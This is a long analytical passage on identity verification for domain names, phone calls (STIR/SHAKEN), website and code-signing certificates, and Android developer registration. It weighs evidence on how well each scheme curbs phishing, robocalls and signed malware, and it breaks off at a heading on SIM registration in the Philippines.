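ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) stresses that these are correlations. For example, free website certificates, which a later section explains, were associated with 81% fewer phishing names, but phishers can use these certificates too, so giving them away seems unlikely to drive phishers off. Strict registrars may also have fewer phishing names because they have fewer customers of every kind. When the researchers compared phishing names with about 15,400 harmless ones, restrictions were associated with only 19% lower odds that a name was malicious.

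Governments have been quick to cite the 70% figure. Registrars currently have 15 days after a sale to verify contact details, but phishing campaigns often succeed within hours, so the GAC wants verification before a new name starts working. That would probably help, at least by slowing down anyone who registers names in bulk with made-up addresses. But the 70% is a difference between registrars at a time when phishers can switch from one to another. If the rule applied everywhere, they couldn't avoid it by switching, and some would comply using throwaway mailboxes instead of giving up. Nosyk and colleagues expect that identity checks everywhere would push some attackers towards using stolen identities or breaking into legitimate websites.

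Spammers moved to other domain endings when the registry for .cn, China's country domain, began to demand documents and raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10. Identity checks also vary in quality. ICANN notes that both .dk and .cn require proof of identity, yet .dk has little abuse and .cn remains among the most abused endings.

Quick suspension, by contrast, seems to deter phishers very little. On average, registrars took down the phishing names in the study about an hour after the names appeared on a blocklist, and reporting a name to the registrar made no clear difference. How long names survived at a registrar was almost unrelated to how many phishers went there. An hour may be long enough to collect some passwords, and nearly half the names had cost $2 or less.

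### Article 28 of the EU's NIS2 directive

The European Union now backs part of the system with law through NIS2, a cybersecurity directive whose requirements each member state must write into national law. The European Union's *Article 28, Database of domain name registration data* requires registries and companies that register names to keep accurate and complete data, including the information needed to identify and contact the holder. CircleID's *NIS2* notes that the duty also extends to resellers and proxy services. Unlike ICANN's request service, which registrars can leave at any time, these national laws are binding on the registrars they cover.

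However, Article 28 of the directive does not settle who must verify the data, which data they must verify, or how, as SIDN, the Dutch registry, notes in *Uniform implementation of NIS2 article 28 remains a long way off*. National experts have agreed on recommendations, but these are not legally binding, as DNS Research Federation's *NIS2 Cooperation Group guidance* explains.

Germany's NIS2 law took effect in December 2025. webhosting.today's *NIS2 is reshaping hosting whether you are ready or not* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the large registrar IONOS made its business customers' registration data public and withdrew its WHOIS privacy option for every domain ending it sells. This reverses part of the 2018 redaction, at least for companies. IP Twins' *NIS2 for Domain Name Managers* (2026) reports that the German registry now runs a risk assessment whenever somebody registers a name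 or changes the holder's details. Austria's law did not take effect until 1 October 2026, according to nic.at's *NIS2 and NISG2026*.

Punktum dk, the Danish registry, reports that Denmark's final rules require verification of only an email address or a telephone number, and only at registration. The registry does check identity for .dk names, but a Danish company selling names under other endings could apparently meet the national rules by confirming that an email address works. The DNS Research Federation warns that differences between national rules create a risk of forum shopping, in which companies set up wherever the rules suit them best. Phishers already choose registrars by price and convenience, and they could choose countries the same way.

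## Signed caller ID on telephone networks

STIR/SHAKEN, a standard for signed caller ID, is probably the closest large-scale precedent for the signed identifiers that engineers are designing for AI agents. Under it, phone companies in the United States are supposed to vouch for their customers on every call, whereas a domain registrar checks its customer's details at most once.

Caller ID needed a signature because phone networks generally display whatever number the caller's equipment supplies. With internet calling software, a fraudster can display the number of a bank or a police station, which is known as spoofing. Phone companies can't reject every number that doesn't match the line, because some spoofing is legitimate, such as when a business shows its main number on calls from every desk. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Federal Government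 to Strengthen ‘Know Your Upstream Provider’* (2026), Americans received more than 29.6 billion scam texts and robocalls (automated calls, usually with a recorded message) in 2025 and lost nearly $2 billion to them.

### How a phone company signs a call

STIR is a set of protocols from the engineers who write internet standards, and SHAKEN is the phone industry's specification for using them. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a long set of proposals from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US phone companies, describes how they work together. Suppose a dentist in Ohio calls a patient:

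1. The dentist's phone company (the originating company) decides how much it knows about the dentist and the dentist's right to use the number.
2. Its software writes a short record containing the calling number, the number dialled, the time and an attestation level of A, B or C. It signs the record with the company's secret key and puts it in the message that sets up the call, along with a link to the company's certificate.
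3. Any companies that carry the call in between pass the record on.
4. The patient's phone company takes the public key from the certificate and checks the signature, much as the railway checked Ana's ticket order.

The patient's company can then use the result in the software that decides whether to block the call or label it as spam. The attestation levels have these meanings:

- **A (full):** the signing company put the call onto the network, can identify the customer, and has verified that the customer may use the number.
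- **B (partial):** the company put the call onto the network and can identify the customer, but has not verified the number.
- **C (gateway):** the company has no relationship with the caller, typically because the call came from abroad, or it cannot meet the conditions for an A or a B.

The caller's phone company signs the call. A valid A-level signature on the dentist's call shows that a particular Ohio phone company vouches for the number, but the dentist's name stays in that company's files. An A also doesn't show that the caller is honest, because a fraudster who rents a number and uses it openly is entitled to one.

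### Who may sign

An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority, sets the rules. A contractor, iconectiv, gives approved phone companies a token, which they present to one of 11 certification authorities to get their certificates. (The next section covers the similar authorities that issue certificates to websites.) Certificates expire, so a phone company has to present a valid token each time it needs a new one.

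To get a token, a company needs a revenue form on file with the FCC, an industry company code, and an entry in the Robocall Mitigation Database, where phone companies describe what they do to stop illegal calls. The FCC points out that none of these requirements involves checking whether the applicant is a legitimate business.

The Governance Authority can revoke a token if its holder signs calls improperly. It has done so after the FCC took action against a company, but the only tokens it has permanently revoked on its own initiative belonged to companies that failed to pay their fees or to supply the revenue data used to calculate them. It says other companies corrected their violations and either avoided revocation or got their tokens back. As far as the FCC knows, the Governance Authority has never suspended or removed a certification authority. Revocation works only if other companies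 check for it, and the industry's traceback group found a few companies that kept signing calls after losing their certificates.

In 2020, the FCC acted under the TRACED Act to order phone companies to adopt the standard on the parts of their networks that use internet technology. Small companies had until June 2022 or June 2023, depending on whether they owned their equipment. The FCC later extended the requirement to companies that bring in foreign calls and to some that carry calls between other companies. Older networks remain exempt, as do resellers that don't control the equipment needed for signing.

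Removing a company from the database is a stronger sanction than revoking its certificate. Phone companies may accept calls only from listed companies, so a company that the FCC removes can no longer reach American phones through any phone company that obeys the rule.

### What an A is worth

TransNexus, which sells software for signing and screening calls, publishes monthly figures from hundreds of phone companies that use its products. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls reached the receiving company with a signature, the highest share in more than five years of measurement. Robocalls made up 3.2% of all calls, 1.6% of A-level calls, 3.8% of B-level calls and 7.8% of C-level calls, so the levels at least rank calls correctly by risk.

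These rates, combined with the share of calls at each level, give an estimate of how many robocalls carry an A. For every 10,000 calls:

| Level | Calls | Robocall rate | Robocalls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3,380 | 1.6% | 54 |
| B | 570 | 3.8% | 22 |
| C | 800 | 7.8% | 62 |
| A, B and C together | 4,750 | 2.9% | 138 |

The three levels add up to 47.5% of calls, but 54.8% of calls arrived signed, which leaves 7.3% signed but without a level. It is unclear whether the 3.2% covers all calls or only signed ones.

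If the 3.2% robocall rate covers every call, 320 of every 10,000 calls were robocalls, and the 54 with an A-level attestation made up 17% of them. If it covers only signed calls, as the chart title "Signed Robocalls by Attestation" suggests, about 175 of the 5,480 signed calls were robocalls, and 31% of those had an A. Leaving out the calls without a level raises that to 39%, so probably 30% to 40% of signed robocalls had an A. The share of all robocalls must be lower, since unsigned calls have no level. It would be about 17% if unsigned calls were robocalls as often as signed calls were, and about 10% if they were robocalls as often as C-level calls were.

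An A lowers the chance that a call is a robocall from 3.2% to 1.6%. This roughly halves the odds, which doesn't help much if the recipient is already suspicious. Suppose a caller claims to be from the recipient's bank and asks for a passcode, and the recipient thinks there is a 50% chance of fraud. Halving the odds lowers that to 33%, which is still far too high to read out the passcode.

Even this is probably generous, because it assumes that an A is as informative about fraud as it is about robocalls. Many robocalls are legal reminders from schools and pharmacies, while fraudsters have a particular reason to seek an A. The FCC cites an American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 illegally spoofed calls, in which the callers displayed the numbers of 47 big companies in banking, retail and healthcare. Over half of these calls carried an A or a B.

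### Companies that vouch for customers they haven't checked

The best-known false attestation involved 3,978 robocalls that played an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. The calls showed a spoofed number, but the originating company, Lingo Telecom, gave them all an A attestation. The FCC found that Lingo had relied on a general assurance from its customer that the customer had a right to the numbers it used. Lingo's signatures were cryptographically valid, but the company had never checked the customer's claim.

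Some of these errors come from the way companies buy and sell phone service. A call centre may rent its numbers from one company and place its calls through a cheaper one. The cheaper company knows the call centre but not whether it has the right to use the numbers, so it should normally give a B. If the call centre buys service through one or more resellers, the company that signs may know only the reseller it sells to. Under the industry's specification, each company decides what counts as a legitimate right to use a number, and the FCC believes some companies interpret this too broadly.

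Calls from invalid numbers are a cleaner test, since nobody can have a right to use them. TNS, a call analytics vendor, told the FCC that in the first half of 2025 some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while other carriers gave one to 57%. Carelessness could explain much of this, but companies also have little financial reason to be careful. Numeracle, which sells caller verification, observes that originating companies earn money from the volume of calls, not their integrity. Numeracle has an interest in this argument because it wants someone other than the phone companies to do the checking.

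A small group of companies seems to be responsible for most of the harm. ZipDX, a phone company that analyses robocalls, attributed 80% of the illegal calls it examined to 25 carriers. In August 2026 the ten signers with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71% of their calls, according to TransNexus. That figure covers all their calls, not just the robocalls, and was 98.6% a month earlier, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026). The drop probably doesn't mean that these companies became more honest. In August they gave a C to 27% of their calls, and 69% of those were robocalls. ZipDX argues that some companies deliberately choose a lower level than they should so that their calls attract less scrutiny.

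Attestation that is too low can also hurt innocent callers. Convo runs a video relay service, in which an interpreter places phone calls for deaf people. Its phone company said it would give these calls a C attestation, and Convo fears that other companies will block them or mark them as spam. The callers are easy to identify, since they have to register to use the service, but the standard doesn't fit a call in which one company knows the user and another puts the call onto the network.

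### Signatures lost on older networks

A signature can travel only over networks that use internet technology. Messages on older switched networks have no place for it, so one old link anywhere along the route removes it. The receiving company then gets an unsigned call, even if the originating company signed it correctly.

How often this happens depends heavily on which companies handle the call. TNS (2026) reports that 85% of traffic between the largest US carriers carried a signature in 2025, but only 17.5% between smaller carriers did. TransNexus' 54.8% therefore reflects its own customers' mix of calls and may not hold for the whole country. TransNexus' figure also fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025 before rising to the current record.

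Some companies may route calls over older connections on purpose. ACA International, a trade body for debt collectors, and other groups contend that scammers do this to strip out the signature, because a call with no attestation may be less likely to be blocked than one with a suspicious record. TransNexus notes that a company could do this while still claiming to comply with the rules. But the route alone doesn't prove intent, because phone companies often choose the cheapest path for a call, and that path may include old equipment.

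### Foreign callers and SIM boxes

When an unsigned call arrives from abroad showing an American number, the US company that brings it in must sign it, normally with a C. Scammers can avoid that by making the call look domestic. According to data the American Bankers Association gave the FCC, most illegal calls start inside the United States, because the people behind them have set up American phone companies. One of these companies places the call, and once the victim answers, a second internet call connects them to a scammer overseas. The phone company exists, but its entry in the register doesn't lead to the person in charge, just as with a Montana company that owns a Californian's car.

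The industry is working on a way for countries to accept each other's signatures. This could help honest foreign callers, but it would require American companies to rely on attestations from companies that the FCC may have no power to punish. The FCC has asked whether US authorities would have sufficient jurisdiction over misuse.

A SIM box, by contrast, produces a call with an apparently sound signature. It is a device that holds many SIM cards and turns internet calls into ordinary mobile calls. The mobile carrier sees one of its own subscribers using a number that it issued, and gives the call an A. TNS describes this as a way of bypassing the standard's checks. But the A may be perfectly accurate about the number. The carrier's mistake, if it made one, came earlier, when it sold the SIM card to somebody it couldn't identify. (A later section covers laws that require people to register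 SIM cards.)

Renting numbers in bulk has much the same effect. The FCC has warned that robocallers obtain large quantities of numbers to get around anti-robocall defences. A caller with thousands of genuine numbers doesn't need to spoof any, and can switch to another whenever people start to block one. Stricter signing would do little to stop this, because the signatures are already correct.

### Tracing a call back to its source

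The signature does not identify the caller, so investigators use a procedure called traceback. The Industry Traceback Group starts with a suspicious call and asks each phone company in the path where it got the call, until it reaches the company whose customer made it. A surviving signature can speed this up because it identifies the company that signed. ZipDX found that the originating company had signed the call in about 65% of tracebacks. Traceback can still work for the rest, but it depends more on every company along the route replying.

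Phone companies must respond within 24 hours to a request to help identify a caller. Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCC cut off eight companies that had failed to respond to several requests. Other companies had two days from 13 November to stop accepting their calls. This is a better arrangement than the one for domain names, because a phone company that won't help can lose its access to the network, whereas registrars could leave ICANN's request service.

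The FCC has also used the Robocall Mitigation Database on a larger scale. Carr (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, says that the agency removed nearly 1,400 companies in the summer of 2025 because of deficient filings. That is a large number for a database that listed 10,872 companies the following April. But a deficient filing isn't proof of illegal calls, and some of the removed companies may have carried few calls. Law360's *FCC Boots Call Provider From US Networks Over Robocalls* describes a single case, in which the FCC blocked a Denver company that never gave the agency a satisfactory explanation of how it would stop illegal robocalls.

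Removal doesn't always last. ACA International complains that sanctioned companies reappear under new names, and the traceback group has identified sets of companies that seem to be fronts for the same owner. The FCC is looking into whether some people file dummy entries in the database so that robocallers have a new company ready when they need one. This resembles the scheme in Texas, where false dealers used the state's own system to issue plates.

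A successful traceback achieves little if other phone companies keep carrying calls from the company it identifies. Consumer advocates at the National Consumer Law Center cite SK Teleco, which tracebacks repeatedly identified as a source of scam robocalls. The companies that took its calls learned of this each time and kept carrying them. Official action can also be slow. According to the Illinois Attorney General, a task force of state attorneys general sent warning letters in 2025 to 37 small phone companies that were disregarding their duties, but the FCC did not order six of them to fix their problems or lose access until late August 2026.

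### The FCC's proposals of May 2026

The FCC's proposals of 20 May 2026 concentrate on phone companies rather than callers. The United States has about 471 million retail phone connections but fewer than 11,000 companies in the database. Each company takes calls directly from only a small number of the others, so checking those companies should be much easier than checking every customer.

A company already has to take reasonable steps to make sure that its upstream providers, the companies that send it calls, aren't passing on a high volume of illegal ones. The proposals would instead require it to prevent all illegal calls from them. Before signing or renewing a contract, the company would have to collect the upstream provider's real business address (not a post office box or virtual office), the names of everyone who owns 10% or more, and copies of its leaders' identity documents. It would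 also have to speak to at least one of the owners or managers and compare the provider's details with those of other providers, to catch a banned company that had returned under a new name. The company would then monitor the provider's calls and refuse service if the evidence gave it a reasonable basis for expecting illegal ones. The Governance Authority would carry out similar checks before issuing a token.

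The FCC would write the three attestation levels into its own rules and specify how a company can verify a customer's right to a number. The signing company could rely on having assigned the number itself. For some resellers, it could also accept a delegate certificate, a credential in which the company that assigned the number confirms who may use it. A customer's general promise to use only its own numbers, which Lingo accepted, would not be enough. Companies could not sell higher attestation levels or lower a customer's level as a punishment. The starting penalty would be $1,000 for each call with an improper attestation, which would have come to almost $4 million for the Biden calls, and $2,500 for each call that got through because a company failed to check its upstream provider.

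Several proposals deal with missing signatures. Companies would not be allowed to deliberately route a call over an older network when they could use a newer one. They would have to block most unsigned calls that reached them over internet connections, with exceptions for emergency calls. They would also have to add a C-level signature to calls arriving from older networks. The FCC would also end the exemption for companies that cannot obtain a token. Of the 338 companies that claimed it, 272 gave a reason that belongs to a different exemption.

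The FCC itself raises some of the strongest objections. If companies must block unsigned internet calls, dishonest companies may connect only through older networks, where a missing signature proves nothing. Another proposal would make resellers choose the attestation level for their own customers and require the originating company to sign with that choice. Resellers know their customers better, but the originating company might have to sign a call with an A-level attestation without knowing whether the caller had a right to the number. Companies could also use the new checks as a pretext for refusing service to competitors, so the FCC would require an objectively reasonable basis for a refusal and protect companies that have one from liability.

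In September 2026, 49 attorneys general supported the checks on upstream providers and asked for more regular monitoring. The FCC had not made a final decision on the proposals by then and does not appear to have made one since. It had already opened related proceedings on customer checks in April and on the database in July. It has also proposed a scorecard of how well phone companies tackle illegal robocalls (Keith, 2026, *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance*).

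The FCC has acted more quickly on the supply of numbers. On 19 November it voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers, according to *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026). Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* reports that internet phone companies will need new national security certifications to get numbers directly, whether they are existing holders or new applicants. These rules may make it harder to obtain numbers in bulk, but they don't change how companies sign calls. The May proposals would change signing, but they would not take effect until at least 12 months after official publication, even if the FCC adopted them at once.

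## Certificates for websites and software

Phone companies sign calls because the FCC ordered them to, and almost half of the calls in TransNexus' figures still arrive without a signature. Websites adopted a similar technology far more completely, although no general law required it.

When a browser opens an "https" address, it encrypts the connection and checks the site's certificate, which ties a domain name to a public key. Organizations called certificate authorities issue these certificates. If a bakery wants one for its domain, its server generates a pair of keys and sends the public one to an authority. The authority replies with a random string and asks the server to publish it at a particular address on the bakery's site, which only someone who controls the site can do. Once the authority finds the string, it signs a certificate containing the domain name, the public key and an expiry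 date. A visitor's browser then checks the authority's signature and makes the server prove that it holds the matching secret key.

Companies that make browsers and operating systems ship their products with a list of authorities they have chosen to trust. Any authority on the list can issue a certificate for any domain, so an attacker needs only one of them to fail. APNIC's *Ten years of Let's Encrypt* (2026) describes how people obtained certificates from DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, for domains they had no connection to. This let attackers intercept connections to services such as Gmail. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists in 2011, and it went bankrupt within weeks. Authorities now record website certificates in public logs, where domain owners can look for certificates they never requested.

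### How encrypted connections became normal

*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30% to 45% of page visits in Google's Chrome browser used HTTPS in 2015. According to the same paper, the share reached 95% to 99% by about 2020 and has hardly changed since. Let's Encrypt's *10 years* (2025) gives lower figures based on Firefox data, with a rise from below 30% to around 80% worldwide and close to 95% in the United States. Some of the remaining traffic without HTTPS is on private networks. Many home routers use the address 192.168.0.1, for example, so it has no single owner to whom an authority could issue a certificate.

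Let's Encrypt is a non-profit certificate authority that issued its first certificate in September 2015. It charges nothing, and a server can request and renew its certificates without anyone filling in a form. An established authority, IdenTrust, vouched for it from the start, so browsers accepted its certificates before they had added it to their own lists. Aas (2025), in *A Note from our Executive Director*, puts its reach at more than 700 million websites and its output at ten million certificates on some days. If a clerk had to spend five minutes on the identity documents behind each certificate, ten million a day would take more than 100,000 clerks. (Renewals might not need a fresh check, but even the first round would be an enormous job.)

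Browser makers pushed websites to adopt HTTPS. Chrome labels a site without it "Not Secure", and Thompson and colleagues announced that from version 154, planned for October 2026, Chrome would by default ask users for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS for the first time. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one such warning a week. Google could consider this stricter rule only because nearly every site already used HTTPS. In 2015, the warning would have appeared on most of the pages people visited, and many would have switched to another browser.

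Free certificates and browser warnings spread during the same years, so it is hard to separate their effects. Aas claims a leading role for Let's Encrypt but not all the credit.

These certificates do not show who owns a site. A phisher who registers a domain name controls it, so they can pass the authority's test and get a certificate, and victims' connections to the phishing site are then encrypted. Anyone who wants to know who is behind the site has to check the domain registration records, which have gaps. HTTPS probably spread so easily partly because website owners did not have to reveal anything a dishonest owner would want to hide, so they had no reason to evade it.

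### Extended validation and the second Stripe, Inc

Certificate authorities began selling extended validation (EV) certificates, which identify a website's owner, in 2007. Before issuing one, the authority checks that the applicant is a genuine legal entity and, if it is a business, that it physically exists, according to The Register's *Google to bury indicator for Extended Validation certs in Chrome* (2019). Browsers displayed the company's name in or beside the address bar, often in green.

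In 2017 the blogger Ian Carroll formed a company in Kentucky called "Stripe, Inc". The well-known payment processor Stripe is incorporated in Delaware. Willison (2017) gives the costs as $100 for the company and $77 for an extended validation (EV) certificate in its name. The whole process took Carroll less than an hour, according to a passage quoted in Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018). At the time, Apple's Safari browser showed the company name in place of the web address, so visitors to Carroll's page saw "Stripe, Inc" and no domain name.

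Carroll really did own a Kentucky company called Stripe, Inc, so nobody had lied or made a clerical error. The problem was that Safari showed the company name, which only has to be unique within one register, instead of the domain name, which is unique worldwide.

The authority, Comodo, revoked the certificate in March 2018, according to *On Comodo CA’s Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate* by its successor, Sectigo. The next month, Hardeman (2018) complained on a Mozilla mailing list that another authority had issued a certificate to the same Kentucky company. Ryan Sleevi replied that the new certificate fully complied with the EV guidelines, and Carroll added that Comodo had taken at least four months to revoke the earlier one.

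Carroll's experiment showed that an attack was possible, but not that criminals were using it. The browser makers gave up on the display for the broader reason that people didn't use it even when the name was right. Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is based, said its own research and earlier academic studies had found that the EV display "does not protect users as intended". Firefox's announcement, *Intent to Ship*, also mentions the problem of companies sharing a name, which had gone unfixed for 18 months. Computerworld's *Chrome, Firefox to expunge Extended Validation cert signals* reports that Safari dropped the company name in 2018, and gives the dates for Chrome and Firefox as September and October 2019. Chrome moved the information to a panel behind the padlock icon.

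An EV certificate might still help someone trace an owner after the event. An investigator could plausibly have found Carroll by following the certificate to the Kentucky register. But a customer about to type in a card number needs to know whether this is the right Stripe, and a correct entry in a company register doesn't show that.

### How malware gets a valid signature

Software publishers also sign their programs, and the authority is supposed to check the publisher's identity every time. On Windows, the publisher signs a digest of the program and attaches its certificate. The operating system checks both and can show the publisher's name when the program asks for extra privileges. Microsoft's SmartScreen filter also uses the certificate to decide whether to warn the user about a download. A publisher with an ordinary certificate has to build up a reputation, while one with an EV certificate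 starts with a good one. Some antivirus programs skip signed files. A valid signature in someone else's name is therefore worth money to people who write malware.

People have long obtained certificates by deception. In January 2001 the certificate authority Verisign issued two in the name of "Microsoft Corporation" to someone who falsely claimed to work there. In 2017 Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, in *Certified Malware*, made the first systematic attempt to measure how common such abuse was. They began with antivirus reports from 10.9 million computers and removed adware and similar nuisances, whose makers often sign under their own names, which left 153,853 signed files. They counted a file as malware only if at least 20 antivirus products flagged it. This gave 325 files that they could examine by hand.

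Of these, 189 had a proper signature. Most of the other 136 carried a signature copied from a different program, which doesn't match the new file and should fail any check. Yet the researchers found that 34 antivirus products could stop detecting known malware once it had a copied signature.

Kim and colleagues checked what else each certificate behind the properly signed files had signed. If it had signed both harmless programs and malware, a thief had probably stolen the key from an honest publisher. If it had signed only malware, the authority had probably issued it to the attacker. They identified 72 certificates that were probably stolen and 27 that authorities had issued to people impersonating legitimate companies. Eight publishers confirmed a theft, and five of them hadn't known about it.

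The method has a weakness, because attackers can sign some harmless programs first to build up a reputation with SmartScreen. *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) therefore used timing instead. The researchers collected 14,221 properly signed malware files from 2017, which carried 1,163 different certificates. For 603 of the certificates, at least one file had a trusted timestamp showing when it was signed. About 45% of these 603 were used to sign malware within a month of being issued. Thieves would presumably steal keys at any point in a certificate's life, so the high share of early use suggests that authorities issued many certificates directly to criminals.

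The researchers also searched 28 internet forums and found four main sellers. An ordinary certificate usually cost $350 to $500. An EV certificate cost $1,600 in older advertisements and up to $3,000 in newer ones. One seller charged double for a certificate that had a good SmartScreen reputation. Another opened an online shop that displayed its stock, which the researchers checked every five minutes for 104 days. In that time, the shop sold 41 certificates for $16,150, or about $394 each.

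They then looked for the shop's certificates in their malware collection. The shop had said that all its certificates belonged to British publishers, and it had added certificates from the authority Thawte to its stock on only nine of the 104 days. The collection contained five certificates that Thawte had issued to British publishers during that period, each on one of those nine days. If Thawte was equally likely to issue a certificate on any day, the chance of this coincidence is (9/104)⁵, or about 1 in 200,000. If Thawte issued certificates and the shop restocked only on weekdays, the chance is still only about 1 in 40,000, so the five certificates probably came from the shop.

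All five publishers were young companies listed in the British company register. Some had been formed only about a month before they got their certificates, and none seemed to be mainly in the software business. Kozák and colleagues couldn't tell whether the seller had set up shell companies or impersonated real ones.

### From selling certificates to selling signatures

*Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study so far. It covers 3.2 million signed malicious files, including adware. Trusted authorities had issued 11,797 of the certificates used to sign outright malware and revoked only 17.56% of them.

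This study is weaker evidence about shell companies than its size suggests. The researchers classified certificates mainly by the authority's stated reason for revoking them. Because authorities seldom revoked certificates and often gave no reason when they did, the researchers could classify only about 5% of the 11,797: 238 with stolen keys, 184 in the name of a real person or company, and 114 from "fake developers", whose names they couldn't find in a database of companies. But a criminal's properly registered shell company would be in that database, so the researchers would count it as a victim of identity theft.

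The evidence about repeat customers is stronger. Zhao and colleagues found 315 groups of certificates in which the names or keys pointed to a single holder, but authorities had revoked only some of the certificates. In one group, Sectigo revoked two certificates that had signed malware and then issued 16 more to the same attacker. Under industry rules, authorities are supposed to refuse known offenders, but attackers could often get past them by making a small change to a company name, such as a different abbreviation or punctuation mark. Phone companies that the FCC has banned return in much the same way.

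Some certificates can no longer be revoked. An authority must sign its revocation notices, and it may have destroyed the key it needs to do so after its own certificate expired. Of the 9,725 abused certificates that nobody had revoked, 39% met the conditions for this problem. Programs signed with such certificates can remain valid indefinitely, because a timestamp keeps a signature valid after the certificate expires.

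Microsoft also issues code-signing certificates. In the study, its share of the abuse was low relative to its share of the market, and the researchers suggested that it might be highly effective at preventing abuse. Their data ended in October 2024. By May 2025, a criminal group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest was selling signatures made with Microsoft's signing service.

Fox Tempest kept its certificates and signed the malware that customers uploaded, whereas the sellers Kozák and colleagues watched in 2017 handed the certificates over to buyers. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) lists prices of $5,000, $7,500 and $9,000, and customers who paid more got a better place in the queue. Certificates cost far less in 2017, though the products are too different for a direct comparison. One ransomware group used the service to sign fake Microsoft Teams installers and bought advertisements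 to lead people to them.

Applicants to Microsoft's service have to pass identity checks that the company describes as detailed. Microsoft thinks Fox Tempest very likely used the stolen identities of people or businesses in the United States and Canada to pass them. The certificates were valid for only 72 hours, which limits the damage when a thief copies a key. This limit hindered Fox Tempest less, because it could apply for another certificate under its hundreds of accounts, and it obtained more than a thousand in all.

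In May 2026 Microsoft unsealed a lawsuit in New York, seized the group's website and took hundreds of its virtual machines offline. It had also revoked over a thousand certificates. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) reports that criminals were complaining about access to the service, but that the group was trying to move its customers to another company's signing service. In its posts, Microsoft names the ransomware group that bought signatures as a co-conspirator, but it refers to both groups only by names it invented.

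### Android developer verification

Google is now applying an identity requirement to Android apps. Google (2025) originally announced that from September 2026, a verified developer would have to register any app before people in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand could install it on a certified device (one Google has approved). *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026) describes the aim as stopping malicious actors from "hiding behind anonymity".

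Android enforces developer verification on the phone itself. A developer proves their identity and registers each app's name along with evidence of the key used to sign it. When someone tries to install an app, the phone can check whether a verified developer has registered it. According to a summary of Google's plans in thenote.app's *Android developer verification*, Google began adding a system service for this check to most Android devices in June 2026. Google controls both the register and the software that checks it, whereas Windows only warns people about unfamiliar publishers, and its signatures come from dozens of independent authorities.

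The rules that took effect on 30 September are narrower than the original plan. They cover apps from participating stores in the four countries, on certified devices running Android 7 or later, according to Google's *Android developer verification*. TechRepublic's *Google Confirms Timeline for Android Developer Verification* lists seven stores, including Google Play and those of Samsung and Xiaomi. The stores recognise each other's checks, which saves developers paperwork but could let a fraudster choose the store with the weakest checks. *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) reports that expansion to the rest of the world begins in January 2027. The requirement will eventually apply to every source of apps, according to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026).

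Google has started with stores that already deal with developers directly, although its main concern is apps from elsewhere. daily.dev's *Android developer verification* reports Google's claim that malware is 90 times more prevalent among apps from outside its store. Anonymity can't fully explain that gap, because Google Play also scans the apps it offers and removes bad ones. No results from the first two months show whether verification itself reduces malware.

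Independent developers object to having to ask Google's permission. Keep Android Open complains on its campaign page, *Your phone is about to stop being yours*, that developers will have to register, sign Google's contract, pay a fee and hand over government ID even if they never use Google's store. The page quotes F-Droid, a catalogue of free and open-source apps, which calls the plan an "existential threat".

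Google has made several concessions. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 20 devices without paying or showing government ID, and Google has published a guide to registering open-source apps. Users can also still install unregistered apps through an "advanced flow". Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, notes that this flow deliberately adds friction, and Simons reports that it includes a 24-hour wait.

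The campaign's claim that there will be "no opt-out" is therefore wrong, but the developers' worry is reasonable. A day's delay may protect someone whom a fraudster is pressing over the phone to install an app immediately, but it will also put off many people who want to try a small free app. A limit of 20 devices is too low for a project with thousands of users. Forsythe reports that registered apps already account for nearly all installs from Google Play and a large majority of those from elsewhere. These figures count installs, which a few popular apps can dominate, so thousands of small apps could remain unregistered without changing the figures much.

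Verification will probably stop some criminals, particularly those who release large numbers of cheap apps and would need a new identity each time Google banned one. Criminals who can afford Fox Tempest's prices could buy or steal a verified identity. A volunteer who refuses to give Google a passport is unlikely to buy or steal one, and can reach most users only through the 24-hour wait.

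## Real-name SIM cards and company registers

An issuer that compares an applicant's papers with official records can catch an invented name. It has much more trouble when a real person has sold or lent their name, or had it stolen, because the papers are genuine. The record then leads to a stand-in owner. This happens often with SIM cards and companies, which most governments require someone to register in their name.

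### Compulsory SIM registration

A SIM card gives a phone its number and its connection to a mobile network. Operators usually know who their monthly customers are because they bill them, but they don't need to bill prepaid customers, who pay in advance. In several countries, anyone can activate a prepaid card anonymously by buying credit, according to *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs* by GSMA, the trade body for mobile operators. GSMA also reports that 72% of mobile subscriptions were prepaid at the end of 2020.

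Most governments now prohibit anonymous activation of SIM cards so that the police can find the person behind a threatening call or a fraudulent text. Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws* counts 157 governments that required proof of identity in early 2021. Comparitech's *Which governments impose SIM-card registration laws to collect data on their citizens?* counts more than 160 and finds that just over 35 countries also require biometric data, such as fingerprints or a face scan.

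There is little evidence that SIM registration laws reduce crime. Around 2016, when about 90 countries had these laws, the mobile operators' association GSMA wrote that no empirical evidence directly linked registration to a fall in crime. Its members have to pay for registering customers, so it had a reason to be sceptical. But the European Commission also asked EU members for evidence of benefits in 2012, and Privacy International reports that the Commission saw no benefit in a common European approach, either for criminal investigations or for the single market. This doesn't prove that registration is useless, because crime rates change for many reasons and a country that registers every SIM card at once has no unregistered group to compare with.

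### The Philippines since 2022

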